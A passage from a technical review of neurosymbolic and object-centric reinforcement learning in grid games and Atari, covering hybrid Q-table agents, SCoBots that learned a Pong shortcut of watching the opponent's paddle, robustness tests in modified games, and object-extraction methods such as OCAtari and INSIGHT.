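| Random | Random | 70% | 50% |
| Fixed grid | Random | 70% | 50% |

On the fixed grid, DQN quickly found a diagonal route downwards that touched only crosses. This route works because the layout never changes, and when Garnelo and colleagues tested the trained agent on random layouts, it did no better than chance. The hybrid's tables don't record the overall layout, so they worked about as well on random layouts as on the fixed grid.

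The hybrid took about 200 epochs to reach its level of performance on random layouts. Garnelo and colleagues left out of this count the 5,000 pictures used to train the autoencoder, equivalent to another 50 epochs, because the autoencoder needs training only once for all four variants. Including them would make little difference to the comparison, since DQN was still at chance after 1,000 epochs.

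But 1,000 epochs are only 100,000 steps, 1/500 of the 50 million decisions in DQN's standard Atari run. The hybrid learned the random game sooner, but Garnelo and colleagues accept that DQN might eventually learn it with more training. They expect that an agent trained only on the fixed grid would never manage the random game, but they didn't run the experiment long enough to test this.

The hybrid's 70% is also not very good, since three in ten of the objects it collected were circles, and a person could write down a nearly perfect rule for avoiding them. Garnelo and colleagues attribute some of the hybrid's limitations to the *locality assumption* that only objects within a certain distance of each other matter. An agent with a limited view can end up surrounded by circles and spend the rest of the game avoiding them, with crosses just out of range. Such an agent also can't find a route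 like DQN's, which depends on the arrangement of the whole screen.

They accepted this drawback because the design speeds up learning so much. In Pac-Boy, a similar game, the player collects fruit and avoids two ghosts in a maze with 76 positions. Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017) calculate in *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* that the game has about 10²⁸ states. A learner responsible for one piece of fruit needs only the player's position, so it has just 76 states.

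### SRL+CS

d'Avila Garcez, Dutra and Alonso (2018), in *Towards Symbolic Reinforcement Learning with Common Sense*, rebuilt the symbolic half of the prototype and changed it in two ways. They left out the neural half, and gave their agents the type and position of every object directly. Their rebuilt version is called SRL, and the improved one SRL+CS, for "common sense".

The first change is to how the agent learns. When it receives a nonzero reward, SRL+CS updates only the entry for the object the agent is touching, so the circle two cells above no longer gets credit when the agent touches a cross. d'Avila Garcez and colleagues compare the old method to rewarding every piece on a chessboard for a checkmate, including those that had no part in it.

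The second change is to how the agent chooses its moves. SRL+CS divides each Q-value by the square of the object's distance before adding them up:

score(a) = sum over all objects k of Q(sₖ, a) / dₖ²

Suppose several crosses, all four cells away, together add 1.1 more to the score for up than for left, and a circle directly above the agent subtracts 1 from up. With a plain sum, up scores 0.1 higher, so the agent steps onto the circle. After the division, the crosses add only 1.1/16, or about 0.07, more to up than to left, while the circle still subtracts 1, so the agent goes left. The total is now a rule of thumb that puts nearby objects first. It no longer estimates future reward, because a distant cross is still worth a full point.

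They ran six experiments. In the first, the agent had to find a single positive object on grids of increasing size. Ordinary Q-learning over whole screens needed many more steps as the grid grew, and both SRL and SRL+CS learned much faster. The next three used layouts like those of Garnelo and colleagues, with equal numbers of positive and negative objects:

- **Trained on a fixed layout:** more than 90% of the objects that SRL+CS collected were positive. It could not reach 100%, because one move in ten was random during training.
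- **Trained on random layouts:** only SRL+CS learned an effective policy.
- **Trained on the fixed layout and tested on random ones:** SRL+CS reached almost 100%, and SRL only 15%.

In the last of these, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues also compare SRL+CS with the original hybrid (70%) and DQN (50%), but they copied both numbers from the 2016 paper. Their own rebuild did far worse than the original even though it was given every object's position, so the two set-ups must differ in important ways. Part of the gap comes from how they calculated the average, because SRL collected nothing in many runs. The comparison between SRL and SRL+CS is better evidence for the two changes because both ran under the same conditions. Each change helped by itself, but only the two together gave the high scores.

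The DQN results from d'Avila Garcez and colleagues are also weak evidence. Their DQN did poorly even on the fixed layout, which they think is probably because they did little tuning. Garnelo and colleagues' DQN had reached 100% on the fixed layout.

The last two experiments used small layouts and raised the penalty for a negative object to 10 points. The agents trained on one layout, where the solution was to go up and to the right. In the fifth experiment, the symbolic agents successfully applied this solution to a second layout. In the sixth, the same moves led them onto the negative object. Both SRL and SRL+CS collected it before the positive one in every game, and they did worse than Q-learning, which wandered at random.

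The agent had never reached a negative object from below during training, so the entry for moving up in that situation still had its starting value, even though the agent had learned that reaching such objects from other directions was bad. Q-learning stores a separate value for each action in each state, so the agent has to learn for each direction that reaching a negative object is bad, whereas a person would only need to be told that negative objects are bad.

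Anyone could easily have predicted this failure before the test by listing the table entries that training had never updated. You can't do the same check on a DQN, because each training step changes all of its weights a little.

### When separate Q-values do not add up

Neither change deals with the more basic problem that left the HRA agent pushing against a wall under the treasure. The values in each table are based on the assumption that all of the agent's later moves will be the best ones for that table's object.

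Laroche and colleagues analyse it with a small example. The agent has a wall to the south, and there is a piece of fruit worth 1 point two cells away in each of the other three directions. A move north brings one piece closer and takes the agent further from the other two. Walking into the wall changes nothing. The sums are:

- north (and likewise east or west): γ + 2γ³
- south, into the wall: 3γ²

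With γ = 0.9, the discount factor SRL+CS used, moving north has a value of 2.36 and moving into the wall has a value of 2.43. The agent therefore walks into the wall, stays in the same position, and repeats the move forever. Each table's value is based on the agent heading for that table's fruit on the next move, and the sum includes all three values even though these plans are incompatible. The agent gets stuck this way for any discount factor between 0.5 and 1. Dividing by the distance would not help here, because the three pieces of fruit are equally far away.

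Laroche and colleagues compare two alternatives. In the first, each learner evaluates moves as if all later moves will be random. This makes the sums consistent, but the agent avoids ghosts too much, because a random player would often run into them. *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) nevertheless used this kind of agent successfully in the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, with a separate Q-function for every pellet, fruit and ghost. In the second, each learner evaluates the moves that the combined agent will actually make. Juozapaitis and colleagues later used the same idea to make their reward components consistent. This second method guarantees the best policy only if every learner receives the full state, which means giving up the small tables that made learning fast. In Pac-Boy, it still got high scores when the learners received only part of the state.

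### Axioms inside a Q-network

Another line of work keeps the Q-network and gives it symbolic knowledge to use. Badreddine and Spranger (2019), in *Injecting Prior Knowledge for Transfer Learning into Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, based their game on Garnelo and colleagues'. It has a 5-by-5 grid with circles, squares and crosses, and each "scenario" specifies which shapes earn a point and which cost one. Object detectors trained in advance identify the shape in each cell. A person then supplies axioms for the scenario, such as:

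- for every x: circle(x) ↔ goto(x)
- for every x: cross(x) ↔ avoid(x)

A system called Logic Tensor Networks turns these axioms into numbers. It represents a predicate such as "goto" as a small neural network and adjusts it until the axioms hold as well as possible. This produces maps of the grid that show how strongly "goto" and "avoid" apply to each cell. The agent receives these maps together with the original picture and uses a variant of DQN to choose its move.

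Badreddine and Spranger changed the game every 50 epochs and measured how well each agent recovered. When only the colours changed, an agent that saw only the picture had to relearn the game every time, while one that also received the shapes lost less and less with each change. When the roles of the shapes changed, knowing the shapes no longer helped. The agent also needed the maps of "goto" and "avoid", which came from axioms that a person had rewritten for the new scenario. Those maps are a large hint, because most of what there is to learn in this game is which shapes to collect.

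*SymDQN* (Amador and Gierasimczuk, 2025) also uses Logic Tensor Networks, in a similar 5-by-5 game. It adds four modules to a *duelling* DQN, which estimates the value of a state separately from the advantage of each action and then combines the two. One module recognises shapes and another predicts the reward for each shape. The other two use this knowledge to guide what the agent learns and which moves it makes, so that its behaviour is consistent with reasoning about the game.

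In an *ablation study*, which compares versions of a system with different parts removed, the modules significantly improved the agent's performance and precision. Because the design is modular, a person can check what shape the agent has recognised, or what reward it expects from a circle, without interpreting the Q-network. But the longer-term value of each move still comes from that network and is no easier to interpret.

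Games like these have far too many states for a single Q-table. In Badreddine and Spranger's version, each of the 25 cells can be empty or contain the agent or one of three shapes, so there are at most 5²⁵ states, or about 3 × 10¹⁷. Because there is only one agent, the number drops to 25 × 4²⁴, or about 7 × 10¹⁵.

*Sample-Efficient Neurosymbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Veronese, Farinelli and Meli, 2026) guides a DQN with logical rules that may be wrong. The rules express what an agent first learned in small grid worlds. In a game where the agent has to unlock a door, for example, one rule is to pick up a key if it has the same colour as the door. In a larger version of the game, the rules make certain actions more likely when the DQN explores and adjust its Q-values when it doesn't. A confidence setting limits the rules' influence, which also fades during training. The trained agent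 is therefore mostly a DQN again, and the rules describe its initial guidance better than its final policy.

### Whether the symbols mean what their names suggest

Most of these systems get their symbols from outside. d'Avila Garcez and colleagues supplied the objects, Badreddine and Spranger trained their detectors beforehand, and Veronese and colleagues assume there is already a way to translate each state into logical terms. Garnelo and colleagues' autoencoder learned its own types, but from very simple pictures. A later section describes systems that learn to find objects in Atari games.

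An agent that learns its symbols from rewards can play well by following rules about circles and crosses without recognising either correctly. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, call this kind of error a *reasoning shortcut*. Their example is a car with the rule "stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light". The network that detects these things learns only from whether the car was right to stop. It can learn to report a red light whenever there is a pedestrian, and the car will still stop every time it should, but the system's explanation for stopping will be wrong. If someone later adds a rule that in an emergency the car may proceed unless there is a pedestrian, the car could kill a pedestrian whom the network has reported as a red light.

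This could happen in one scenario of Badreddine and Spranger's game, where crosses earn a point and squares and circles each lose one. A shape detector trained only on those rewards could label every square a circle without lowering the agent's score. In another scenario, where squares are worth collecting, the agent would then avoid them, and its explanation would be that they are circles. Badreddine and Spranger's actual detectors don't have this problem because they learned the shapes separately from the rewards. Garnelo and colleagues' types come from how the objects look, so rewards can't distort them either, though a badly chosen threshold could still merge two shapes into one type.

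Labelled examples of each concept are the most direct remedy, but they are often unavailable. Marconato and colleagues also discuss training on several tasks that use the same concepts, since a wrong meaning that works in one task may fail in another. Pannacci, Fanti and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization*, train an agent in roughly this way to follow many different instructions written in temporal logic, which can express requirements such as doing one thing before another. The agent learns what the symbols in the instructions refer to from pictures and occasional rewards, while also learning to act. It performed about as well as an agent given the correct meanings. This is good evidence that the learned symbols are useful for these tasks, but anyone relying on them as explanations would still have to check each one against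 the pictures.

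## Pong agents that watched the opponent instead of the ball

An agent can identify every object on the screen correctly and still base its moves on the wrong one. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) describe a Pong agent that used a decision tree to choose its moves. It easily beat the game's built-in opponent, but the tree compared the vertical positions of the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. Networks that play Pong from pixels seem to have learned something similar, which researchers had not detected from pictures of what those networks respond to.

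### From objects to relations to a tree

The agents are called SCoBots, short for Successive Concept Bottleneck Agents. A *concept bottleneck* is a stage in a model where all the information has to pass through quantities that people have named. SCoBots have one bottleneck for objects and another for relations between objects:

1. An object extractor lists the objects on the screen, with each one's type, current and previous position, size, colour and orientation.
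2. A fixed set of functions computes relations from this list, such as the vertical distance between two objects or the speed of one. A person chooses the functions, and this step involves no learning.
3. A small neural network with two hidden layers of 64 units takes these values and learns, by PPO, which action to choose.
4. VIPER distils the small network into a decision tree, which then plays the game.

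In one state of the game Skiing, the tree steers right because the skier's signed horizontal distance to the left flag is more than 15 pixels. Anyone who knows that skiers have to pass between the flags can judge whether that reason is sensible.

The trees depend heavily on the second step. When Delfosse and colleagues removed the relations and left only the objects' own properties, the trees got worse in six of nine Atari games, but the small networks got noticeably worse only in Seaquest. A network can compute the difference between two positions in its own layers, but a tree needs that difference as an input, as in Kohler and colleagues' programs.

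The number of relations also grows quickly with the number of objects. Three objects form three pairs and 20 form 190, and each pair has several relations. Training a SCoBot with the full set took 21 hours in Kangaroo and 25 in Seaquest, compared with about 11 hours for a network that learned from pixels. With a shorter list chosen by a person, training took 6 hours in Kangaroo and 9 in Seaquest.

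### What the Pong tree tested

For Pong, the list of objects included both paddles and the ball. In the state that Delfosse and colleagues examined, the tree's move depended on the vertical distance between the two paddles. That looked like a mistake until they studied how the opponent moves. The game's program makes the opponent's paddle follow the ball's height with a small delay, so the paddle's height is a good indicator of the ball's.

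To measure how closely the opponent's paddle follows the ball, Delfosse and colleagues had an agent play randomly for 100,000 frames and recorded the heights of both every ten frames. The correlation was 99.6%. If the ball's height were spread evenly over the 156 pixels in which a paddle can move, a player who estimated it from the opponent's paddle would typically be off by about 4 pixels. The player's own paddle is 16 pixels tall, so that is accurate enough to return most shots. The ball also flickers on the Atari screen, which they think made the opponent's paddle the more reliable signal.

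The correlation was measured in random play, and it may be lower against a skilled player, who wins points by sending the ball where the opponent isn't. Returning the ball is also not enough to win. According to Delfosse and colleagues, winning shots come from the outer three pixels at either end of the paddle. Hitting the ball there takes more precision than the opponent's vertical position seems to provide, so the agent may also have used some information about the ball.

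### Hiding the opponent

If the agent relied on the opponent's paddle, as the tree suggested, it should fail when it could no longer see that paddle, even if the ball was still visible. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) had introduced modified Atari games that work by changing values in the console's memory. In one version of Pong, NoEnemy, the opponent is invisible but still plays. In another, LazyEnemy, it stays visible but stops moving after it returns the ball.

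Delfosse and colleagues trained agents on ordinary Pong and tested them on NoEnemy without further training:

| Agent | Training method | Result with the opponent hidden |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Network playing from pixels | PPO | Fell to the level of random play |
| Network playing from pixels | DQN | Similar drop |
| SCoBot with all objects | PPO, then VIPER | Fell to the level of random play |
| SCoBot without the opponent as an input | PPO, then VIPER | Still played well |

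The main experiments used PPO. The DQN results are in an appendix, which describes an agent that easily beat its opponent in ordinary Pong but could not return the ball once the opponent was invisible.

This test matters most for the networks that play from pixels, because nobody can read their policies directly. VIPER distilled the tree from the SCoBot's own small network, which learned separately and from different inputs, so the tree is not evidence about the pixel networks. But both kinds of agent trained on the same game, with the same misleading cue, and failed in the same way without it.

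### Why the importance maps looked right

An *importance map*, or saliency map, marks the parts of the input that most affect a network's output. Maps of the PPO and DQN agents highlighted the ball and both paddles. A good player would probably watch these too, since sending the ball past the opponent requires knowing where the opponent is. An observer could easily conclude that the agents followed the ball and aimed their shots.

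But a map only shows where the important pixels are, and two quite different policies can depend on the same objects. Suppose two invented agents each compute a total from the objects' heights, measured from the bottom of the screen. They move up if the total is positive and down if it is negative:

- agent A: 0.8 × opponent + 0.2 × ball − own paddle
- agent B: 0.2 × opponent + 0.8 × ball − own paddle

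Agent A mostly follows the opponent, and agent B mostly follows the ball. In ordinary play the ball and the opponent are at nearly the same height, so the agents make nearly the same moves. A map would highlight all three objects for both. In the following situations, the ball is at height 100 and the agent's paddle at 90, so the right move is always up:

| Situation | Opponent's height in the input | Agent A | Agent B |
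| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary play | 100 | +10, up | +10, up |
| Opponent has stopped lower down | 60 | −22, down | +2, up |
| Opponent is missing | 0 | −70, down | −10, down |

A perfectly accurate map would show that agent A gives the opponent four times as much weight as the ball. In a real network, though, each pixel's influence changes from screen to screen, and an observer has no standard for how bright the opponent's paddle should be on the map. Even if the brightness were accurate, we could not tell from it whether the network uses the paddle to aim a shot or to estimate where the ball is.

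The two agents behave differently when the opponent stops, a situation that resembles the LazyEnemy version of the game. TU Darmstadt's *Current RL agents consistently learn shortcuts* reports that deep agents with perfect scores and intuitive maps also got worse in that version and chose counterintuitive moves, even though the lazier opponent is easier to beat and nothing is missing from the screen.

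Importance maps are still useful for deciding what to test. Beylier and colleagues combined maps with tests in Breakout. They tracked which objects the networks' attention fell on, and also changed the colours of the bricks, or of the score display and the wall above, to see how well the agents coped. They repeated this after every million steps of training, with ten agents for each of four algorithms, including DQN and PPO. Researchers can use this design to check whether an agent that attends to an object also depends on it.

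### Removing the opponent from the inputs

Delfosse and colleagues fixed this by deleting the opponent from the list of objects and training the agent again. The new SCoBot could play both ordinary Pong and NoEnemy. It scored 17.5 in ordinary Pong, compared with 17.2 for the version that could use the opponent's position, so the shortcut had not raised the score. Without knowing where the opponent was, the new agent won with steep shots that the opponent struggled to reach.

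They call this *concept pruning*. A person can remove an object, a property such as colour, a relation, or an action that does nothing useful in the game. The person can also forbid a relation for only one pair of objects, such as the vertical distance between the two paddles.

An experimenter could do something similar for a DQN by painting over the opponent's paddle in every training frame. The tree's advantage was that it showed which object to remove.

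The SCoBot learned the shortcut despite its symbolic form. Its inputs included the ball's exact position, but it relied on the opponent's paddle instead, because training rewards the use of any cue that leads to points. Somebody still had to read the tree, notice the odd test, and work out how the opponent moves. That test would be much easier to miss in a tree with hundreds of them, or in a game the reader doesn't know well.

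Changing the reward also worked. Delfosse and colleagues gave a SCoBot extra reward for keeping its paddle close to the ball's height, and the resulting agents did not rely on the opponent. The extra reward also gave beginning agents more to learn from. An untrained agent that moves at random wins a point only about once every 2,230 steps, while a beginning agent with the extra reward hit a winning shot about every 820 steps.

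Human guidance can also introduce new errors. In Skiing, the screen shows how many gates the player has passed through, but the reward for them comes only at the end of the run, which makes it hard to learn what the flags are for. Delfosse and colleagues therefore added a reward based on the skier's horizontal distance to the next two flags. The agent learned to stop between the flags and stay there. The researchers had to add a reward for speed to get it to ski down the hill.

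### Scores and test conditions

Delfosse and colleagues conclude that SCoBots do at least as well as deep agents in all nine games and slightly better in five. Here are six of the games, with "guided" meaning that a person pruned the inputs and, in Kangaroo and Skiing, added rewards:

| Game | SCoBot, unguided | SCoBot, guided | Pixel PPO, newer Atari version | Pixel PPO, older Atari version | Human |
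| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pong | 17.2 | 17.5 | 16.4 | 20.9 | 14.6 |
| Boxing | 97.1 | 69.0 | 90.3 | 99.5 | 4.3 |
| Asterix | 5,080 | 5,043 | 2,127 | 10,433 | 8,503 |
| Seaquest | 1,055 | 2,411 | 837 | 1,262 | 20,182 |
| Kangaroo | 2,777 | 4,050 | 790 | 13,297 | 3,035 |
| Skiing | −23,004 | −6,530 | −23,004 | −22,983 | −4,336 |

The conclusion holds only for the newer Atari version, and Boxing is an exception even there. It is one of the five games in which SCoBots supposedly do better, but the guided SCoBot scored 69.0 and the pixel network 90.3.

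On the older version, the pixel network scored more than three times as much as the guided SCoBot in Kangaroo, and twice as much in Asterix. The newer version differs in difficulty because it repeats the previous action a quarter of the time, whatever the agent chooses. The training also differed. The PPO agents learned from clipped rewards on the older version, as DQN does, but Delfosse and colleagues turned clipping off on the newer one because the SCoBots trained without it. Some of the pixel network's poor results on the newer version may come from that choice rather than from a limit on what it can learn. Kangaroo scores are also a doubtful measure of skill, because an agent can earn many points without trying to finish the level.

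All the agents trained for 20 million frames, a tenth of the standard Atari run. This is plenty for Pong but not for Seaquest, where every agent in the table scored far below humans. We therefore can't tell from these results whether SCoBots would match pixel networks over a full run.

The SCoBots also had an easier perceptual task because they received object positions from OCAtari, a tool that reads them from the console's memory almost without error. To simulate a less reliable detector, Delfosse and colleagues hid each object 5% of the time and shifted the positions at random, typically by about 3 pixels. The small networks still learned comparable policies in every game except Kangaroo. The test did not include the distilled trees, in which one noisy number can lead to the wrong branch. A later section describes SCoBots that learned from pixels.

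A list of objects also leaves things out. In Ms. Pacman, the player has to find a way through a maze, but the distances between objects do not show where the walls are.

### Simplified games

The Pong agents relied on a misleading cue in a single game. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Delfosse and Blüml (2025) used HackAtari to look for similar failures across many games. Researchers usually test robustness by making a game harder, but people also do worse on harder games, so a drop in score is difficult to interpret. Delfosse and Blüml mostly made the games easier instead. In one variation, the player has to cross a road with no cars, and in another, the opponent in Pong is easier to beat.

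The agents trained only on the original games and then played the variations without further training. They included DQN, PPO and IMPALA, a method that trains one network on the experience of many copies playing in parallel. People also played the variations, to check that the changes left the games manageable. The preprint gives inconsistent counts of the variations (30 and 32) and the participants (128 and 134).

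People maintained their performance in many of the variations. The deep agents' performance dropped sharply whichever algorithm had trained them, so neither IMPALA's much broader stream of experience nor DQN's reliance on Q-values prevented this. SCoBots' performance dropped less, by about 20% overall, but they still did not match people. Object inputs therefore help but aren't enough, partly because a correct list of objects can contain a misleading cue, as the Pong SCoBot had already shown.

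Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026), in *JAXtari*, repeated this kind of test on rewritten versions of the Atari games. HackAtari can alter only what the console keeps in its memory, whereas the rewritten games allow changes to anything, including the position of the ladders in Kangaroo and the rules for scoring. The team trained PPO agents on 15 games for 10 million steps each, and the agents scored lower on most of the modified versions. In several games, a network that played from pixels failed when only the objects' appearance changed.

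### Absolute and relative positions

How the inputs describe an object's position also matters. Most object-centric agents receive screen coordinates, so "a cauldron just to the right of the player" is a different input at every place on the screen, and the agent has to learn the right response in each. In *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026) subtracted the player's position and velocity from those of every other object. They tried this with a small network and a transformer, a network that computes how much each object should affect the processing of the others. They trained all the agents with PPO or a close variant for 40 million frames.

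To measure robustness, they calculated how much of its performance an agent retained:

(score on the variation − lowest possible score) / (score on the original − lowest possible score)

They tested the agents on HackAtari variations, and also on screens where the whole picture had moved a little but the game was otherwise unchanged. The losses were:

| Agent | Positions | HackAtari variations | Shifted screen |
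| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small network | On the screen | 62% | 44% |
| Small network | Relative to the player | 7% | 5% |
| Transformer | On the screen | 30% | 50% |
| Transformer | Relative to the player | 4% | about 1% |
| Network playing from pixels | None given | 7% | 88% |

Relative positions made the agents far more robust and also improved their play in the original games, where the transformer's human-normalised score rose from 54% to 110%.

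The pixel network's loss of only 7% on the HackAtari variations is hard to reconcile with the large drops in the 2025 study. The two studies used different games and variations, and they averaged the results differently. Derstroff and colleagues report the *interquartile mean*, which discards the top and bottom quarters of the results. An agent whose Pong score fell from 16 to −20 would retain only about 3% of its performance, but that result could be among those discarded. A low average loss therefore doesn't rule out complete failures in a few games, where a shortcut would show.

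Relative positions would not have prevented the Pong shortcut either. The SCoBot's tree already used a relative quantity, the distance between the two paddles. Subtracting the player's position from both the ball's and the opponent's positions leaves them just as closely correlated with each other.

### Whether a failure proves a wrong reason

When an agent's score collapses in a modified game, we learn that the agent depended on something the modification changed, but it is harder to tell what. A network that has only seen Pong with an opponent might fail when the opponent is removed because the picture is unfamiliar, even if it normally follows the ball. In the invented example above, agent B gives the ball four times as much weight as the opponent and still moves the wrong way when the opponent is missing.

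The pixel networks of Derstroff and colleagues lost 88% of their performance when the picture shifted slightly. Every object was still visible and in the same place relative to the others, so a misleading object could not have caused the drop. A network that fragile could also fall to random play in NoEnemy without having learned to follow the opponent.

A failure is easier to interpret when the agent keeps playing competently. Delfosse and colleagues mention an earlier case from CoinRun, a platform game in which the coin was always at the end of the level during training. When researchers moved the coin, the agents ignored it and continued to the end. Unfamiliar images can't explain this well, since the agents still found their way through the level. They had evidently learned to reach the end rather than the coin. The pixel agents in NoEnemy did not skilfully pursue another target in this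 way.

*JAXtari* also acknowledges that some modifications change the objective, the difficulty or the best policy, and recommends reporting different kinds of change separately. For example, HackAtari has a version of Kangaroo without monkeys. An agent that earns most of its points by punching monkeys must score less there, even if it understands both versions perfectly. Changing only an object's appearance avoids this problem, but the network may still merely be confused by the new picture.

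The results from human participants answer part of the objection. Many of the variations are not harder for people, so the agents lack a flexibility that people have. But people know about balls, roads and opponents before they play their first game, so we can't tell from their success whether a particular network failed because of one misleading cue or because it generalises poorly from everything it has seen.

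The evidence that the Pong SCoBot used a shortcut is strong, because its tree compares the two paddles and removing the opponent from its inputs fixed the failure. The repaired agent's success also shows that the ball provides enough information to play NoEnemy. For the PPO and DQN networks that play from pixels, a shortcut is likely but unproven. Their worse play against the lazy opponent is better evidence than the NoEnemy result, because both paddles and the ball remain visible against the lazy opponent. A more direct test would take ordinary Pong screens and move only the opponent's paddle up or down, then only the ball. If the network's preferred move followed the paddle and changed little with the ball, the network would be using the opponent to decide where to go.

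## Learning objects and rules together from Atari pixels

The SCoBots that played Pong received the ball's position from the console's memory, so their mistakes came mainly from the policy. An agent that has to find the ball in the picture can also get its position wrong. Most symbolic agents for Atari avoid this problem because researchers give them the list of objects. A few learn both to find the objects and to choose actions based on them.

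### Where object lists come from

An Atari console has 128 bytes of memory. In *OCAtari*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2023) worked out which of those bytes describe objects. They began with a slower method that finds objects by colour, since each game draws its objects in a few fixed colours. They then let agents play, looked for bytes that changed along with an object's position, and altered single bytes to see what moved on the screen. The resulting tool lists each object's type, position, size and colour, and runs about 50 times faster than the colour method. Its lists differ from what a player sees because they include ghosts that have blinked out of view and leave out the maze in Ms Pac-Man.

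Researchers can also use these lists as labels to train a network. In *Neurosymbolic Imitation Learning with Human Guidance*, Prabhakar, Balaji and colleagues (2026) trained a network to turn a screen into probabilities for statements such as "the player is close to an enemy", then froze it while a rule-based policy learned to imitate human players. They multiplied each probability by a gaze score, which predicts how much people would look at the objects involved. If the network is 90% sure that an enemy is close but the gaze score is 0.1, the rules receive 0.09. A low number can mean that the statement is probably false or that people would probably ignore the objects.

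Other methods need no labels. SPACE, a 2020 network, divides the picture into a grid and estimates for each cell whether it contains an object, where the object is and what it looks like. It learns by redrawing the picture from these estimates. SPACE often misses a ball of a few pixels, perhaps because the ball hardly affects the quality of the redrawn picture. *Boosting Object Representation Learning via Motion and Object Continuity* (Delfosse, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) adds two training signals, together called MOC. One uses moving pixels to show the network where objects are. The other rewards it for describing an object the same way from one frame to the next.

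The usual measure of accuracy is the *F-score*, which combines precision P (the share of reported objects that are real) with recall R (the share of real objects that the method reports) as 2PR/(P + R). *OCAtari* gives these F-scores, in per cent:

| Game | SPACE | SPACE with MOC | Memory reading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Boxing | 24.5 | 70.5 | 90.1 |
| Ms Pac-Man | 0.4 | 90.5 | 87.4 |
| Pong | 10.7 | 87.4 | 94.3 |
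| Space Invaders | 87.5 | 85.2 | 96.9 |
| Tennis | 3.6 | 40.2 | 99.3 |
| Average of seven games | 31.5 | 77.3 | 93.9 |

The figures for memory reading measure its agreement with the colour method, so they fall whenever the memory correctly includes a hidden ghost.

The latest accuracy figures for object discovery in Atari seem to date from 2024. Newer work mostly gives agents the objects instead of having them find objects in pixels. The rewritten games in *JAXtari* supply the object list, and Delfosse and colleagues report that PPO agents using it finish 100 million steps in under 17 minutes, compared with just under an hour from pixels. Emunds and colleagues also give their agents the objects, and *GRAIL* (2026), a hybrid agent that learns what its relations mean, takes its Atari objects from OCAtari.

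### How INSIGHT learns coordinates

Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *End-to-End Neuro-Symbolic Reinforcement Learning with Textual Explanations*, built an agent called INSIGHT that learns object coordinates and a symbolic policy together. Training has four stages:

1. An ordinary neural agent trains for 10 million steps. The researchers save 10,000 consecutive frames from near the end of its training.
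2. FastSAM, a general-purpose vision model, outlines the objects in these frames, and a second model, DeAot, follows them from frame to frame.
3. A smaller convolutional network learns from these outlines to predict whether each object is present, how large it is, and where it is in each of the last four frames. Coordinates run from 0 to 1.
4. The agent plays for another 10 million steps, while the convolutional network and the policy learn together.

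Vision models label the objects automatically, but the quality of the labels varies by game. Their F-score was 97.5% in Pong, 86.5% in Space Invaders and 46.5% in Ms Pac-Man. In Ms Pac-Man, the models found 97.8% of the objects on OCAtari's list, but only 30.5% of the things they marked were on it. Extra objects do less harm than missing ones, because a policy can learn to ignore the extra ones.

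In the fourth stage, two policies share the convolutional network. A neural policy uses the network's internal activations, plays all the training games and learns from reward by PPO. The symbolic policy receives only the coordinates and learns to copy the neural policy's action probabilities. Training minimises a sum of four terms:

L = L(PPO) + L(imitation) + λ₁ L(simplicity) + λ₂ L(coordinates)

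The reward therefore affects how the network finds objects, while the last term keeps the coordinates close to the labels. To measure the effect, Luo and colleagues compared INSIGHT with a version whose perception network stayed frozen in the fourth stage. These are the average coordinate errors for objects that appear in the policy's formula, as a percentage of the screen:

| Game | Frozen | Refined by reward |
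| --- | --- | --- |
| Pong | 3.1 | 1.3 |
| Seaquest | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| Enduro | 12.2 | 6.7 |
| Space Invaders | 11.1 | 8.1 |
| Freeway | 18.7 | 14.8 |
| Breakout | 2.5 | 5.4 |

The error for objects the formula uses fell in eight of the nine games and more than doubled in Breakout. The average error for all objects rose in seven games. Reward seems to make the network more accurate about the objects that matter for the score and somewhat less accurate about the rest. The comparison is imperfect because each version has its own formula, which may use different objects.

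An agent can also play well with inaccurate coordinates. In Freeway, where the player guides a chicken across a road, INSIGHT scored higher than the human tester even though its coordinates had an average error of nearly 15% of the screen. A good score is therefore weak evidence that a variable called "car position" contains the position of a car.

### Scores and equations

The symbolic policy is a small network whose units compute squares, cubes, products and sums. The simplicity term pushes its weights towards zero, so that what remains can be written out as equations. Luo and colleagues compared it with two PPO networks, one that used the perception network's internal activations and one that received only the coordinates:

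| Game | INSIGHT | PPO, from pixels | PPO, from coordinates | Human |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pong | 20.9 | 20.4 | 19.8 | 9.3 |
| Beam Rider | 3,828 | 3,868 | 1,614 | 5,775 |
| Enduro | 844 | 677 | 934 | 310 |
| Q*bert | 16,979 | 17,879 | 13,269 | 13,455 |
| Space Invaders | 1,233 | 1,185 | 718 | 1,652 |
| Seaquest | 2,666 | 1,805 | 1,411 | 20,182 |
| Breakout | 410 | 260 | 357 | 32 |
| Freeway | 32.7 | 28.7 | 32.4 | 29.6 |
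| Ms Pac-Man | 3,043 | 2,737 | 2,257 | 15,693 |

INSIGHT matched the pixel network overall, which earlier symbolic agents had not done. Its lead in some games is less certain because each average covers only three runs, and the pixel network's results in Enduro and Breakout varied greatly between runs. A standard PPO program scored 1,007 in Enduro, more than INSIGHT, and 388 in Breakout.

The symbolic policy also beat the network that received the same kind of coordinates in eight of nine games, even though a network can represent more complicated policies. Luo and colleagues attribute this to INSIGHT's use of the neural policy for exploration, which works poorly from coordinates. The equations only have to imitate the neural policy.

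The equations for Pong are hard to read. Each of the three actions has two scores, and four of the six scores have about 20 terms or more. Some terms are products, such as the paddle's height two frames ago times the opponent's height three frames ago. But the variables have names, so a reader can compare the sizes of their coefficients. In one score for moving down, the opponent's height in the previous frame has a coefficient of −2.8, while no coefficient for the ball is larger than 0.15. Luo and colleagues concluded that this agent, too, was exploiting the opponent's predictable movements.

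### Explanations from GPT-4

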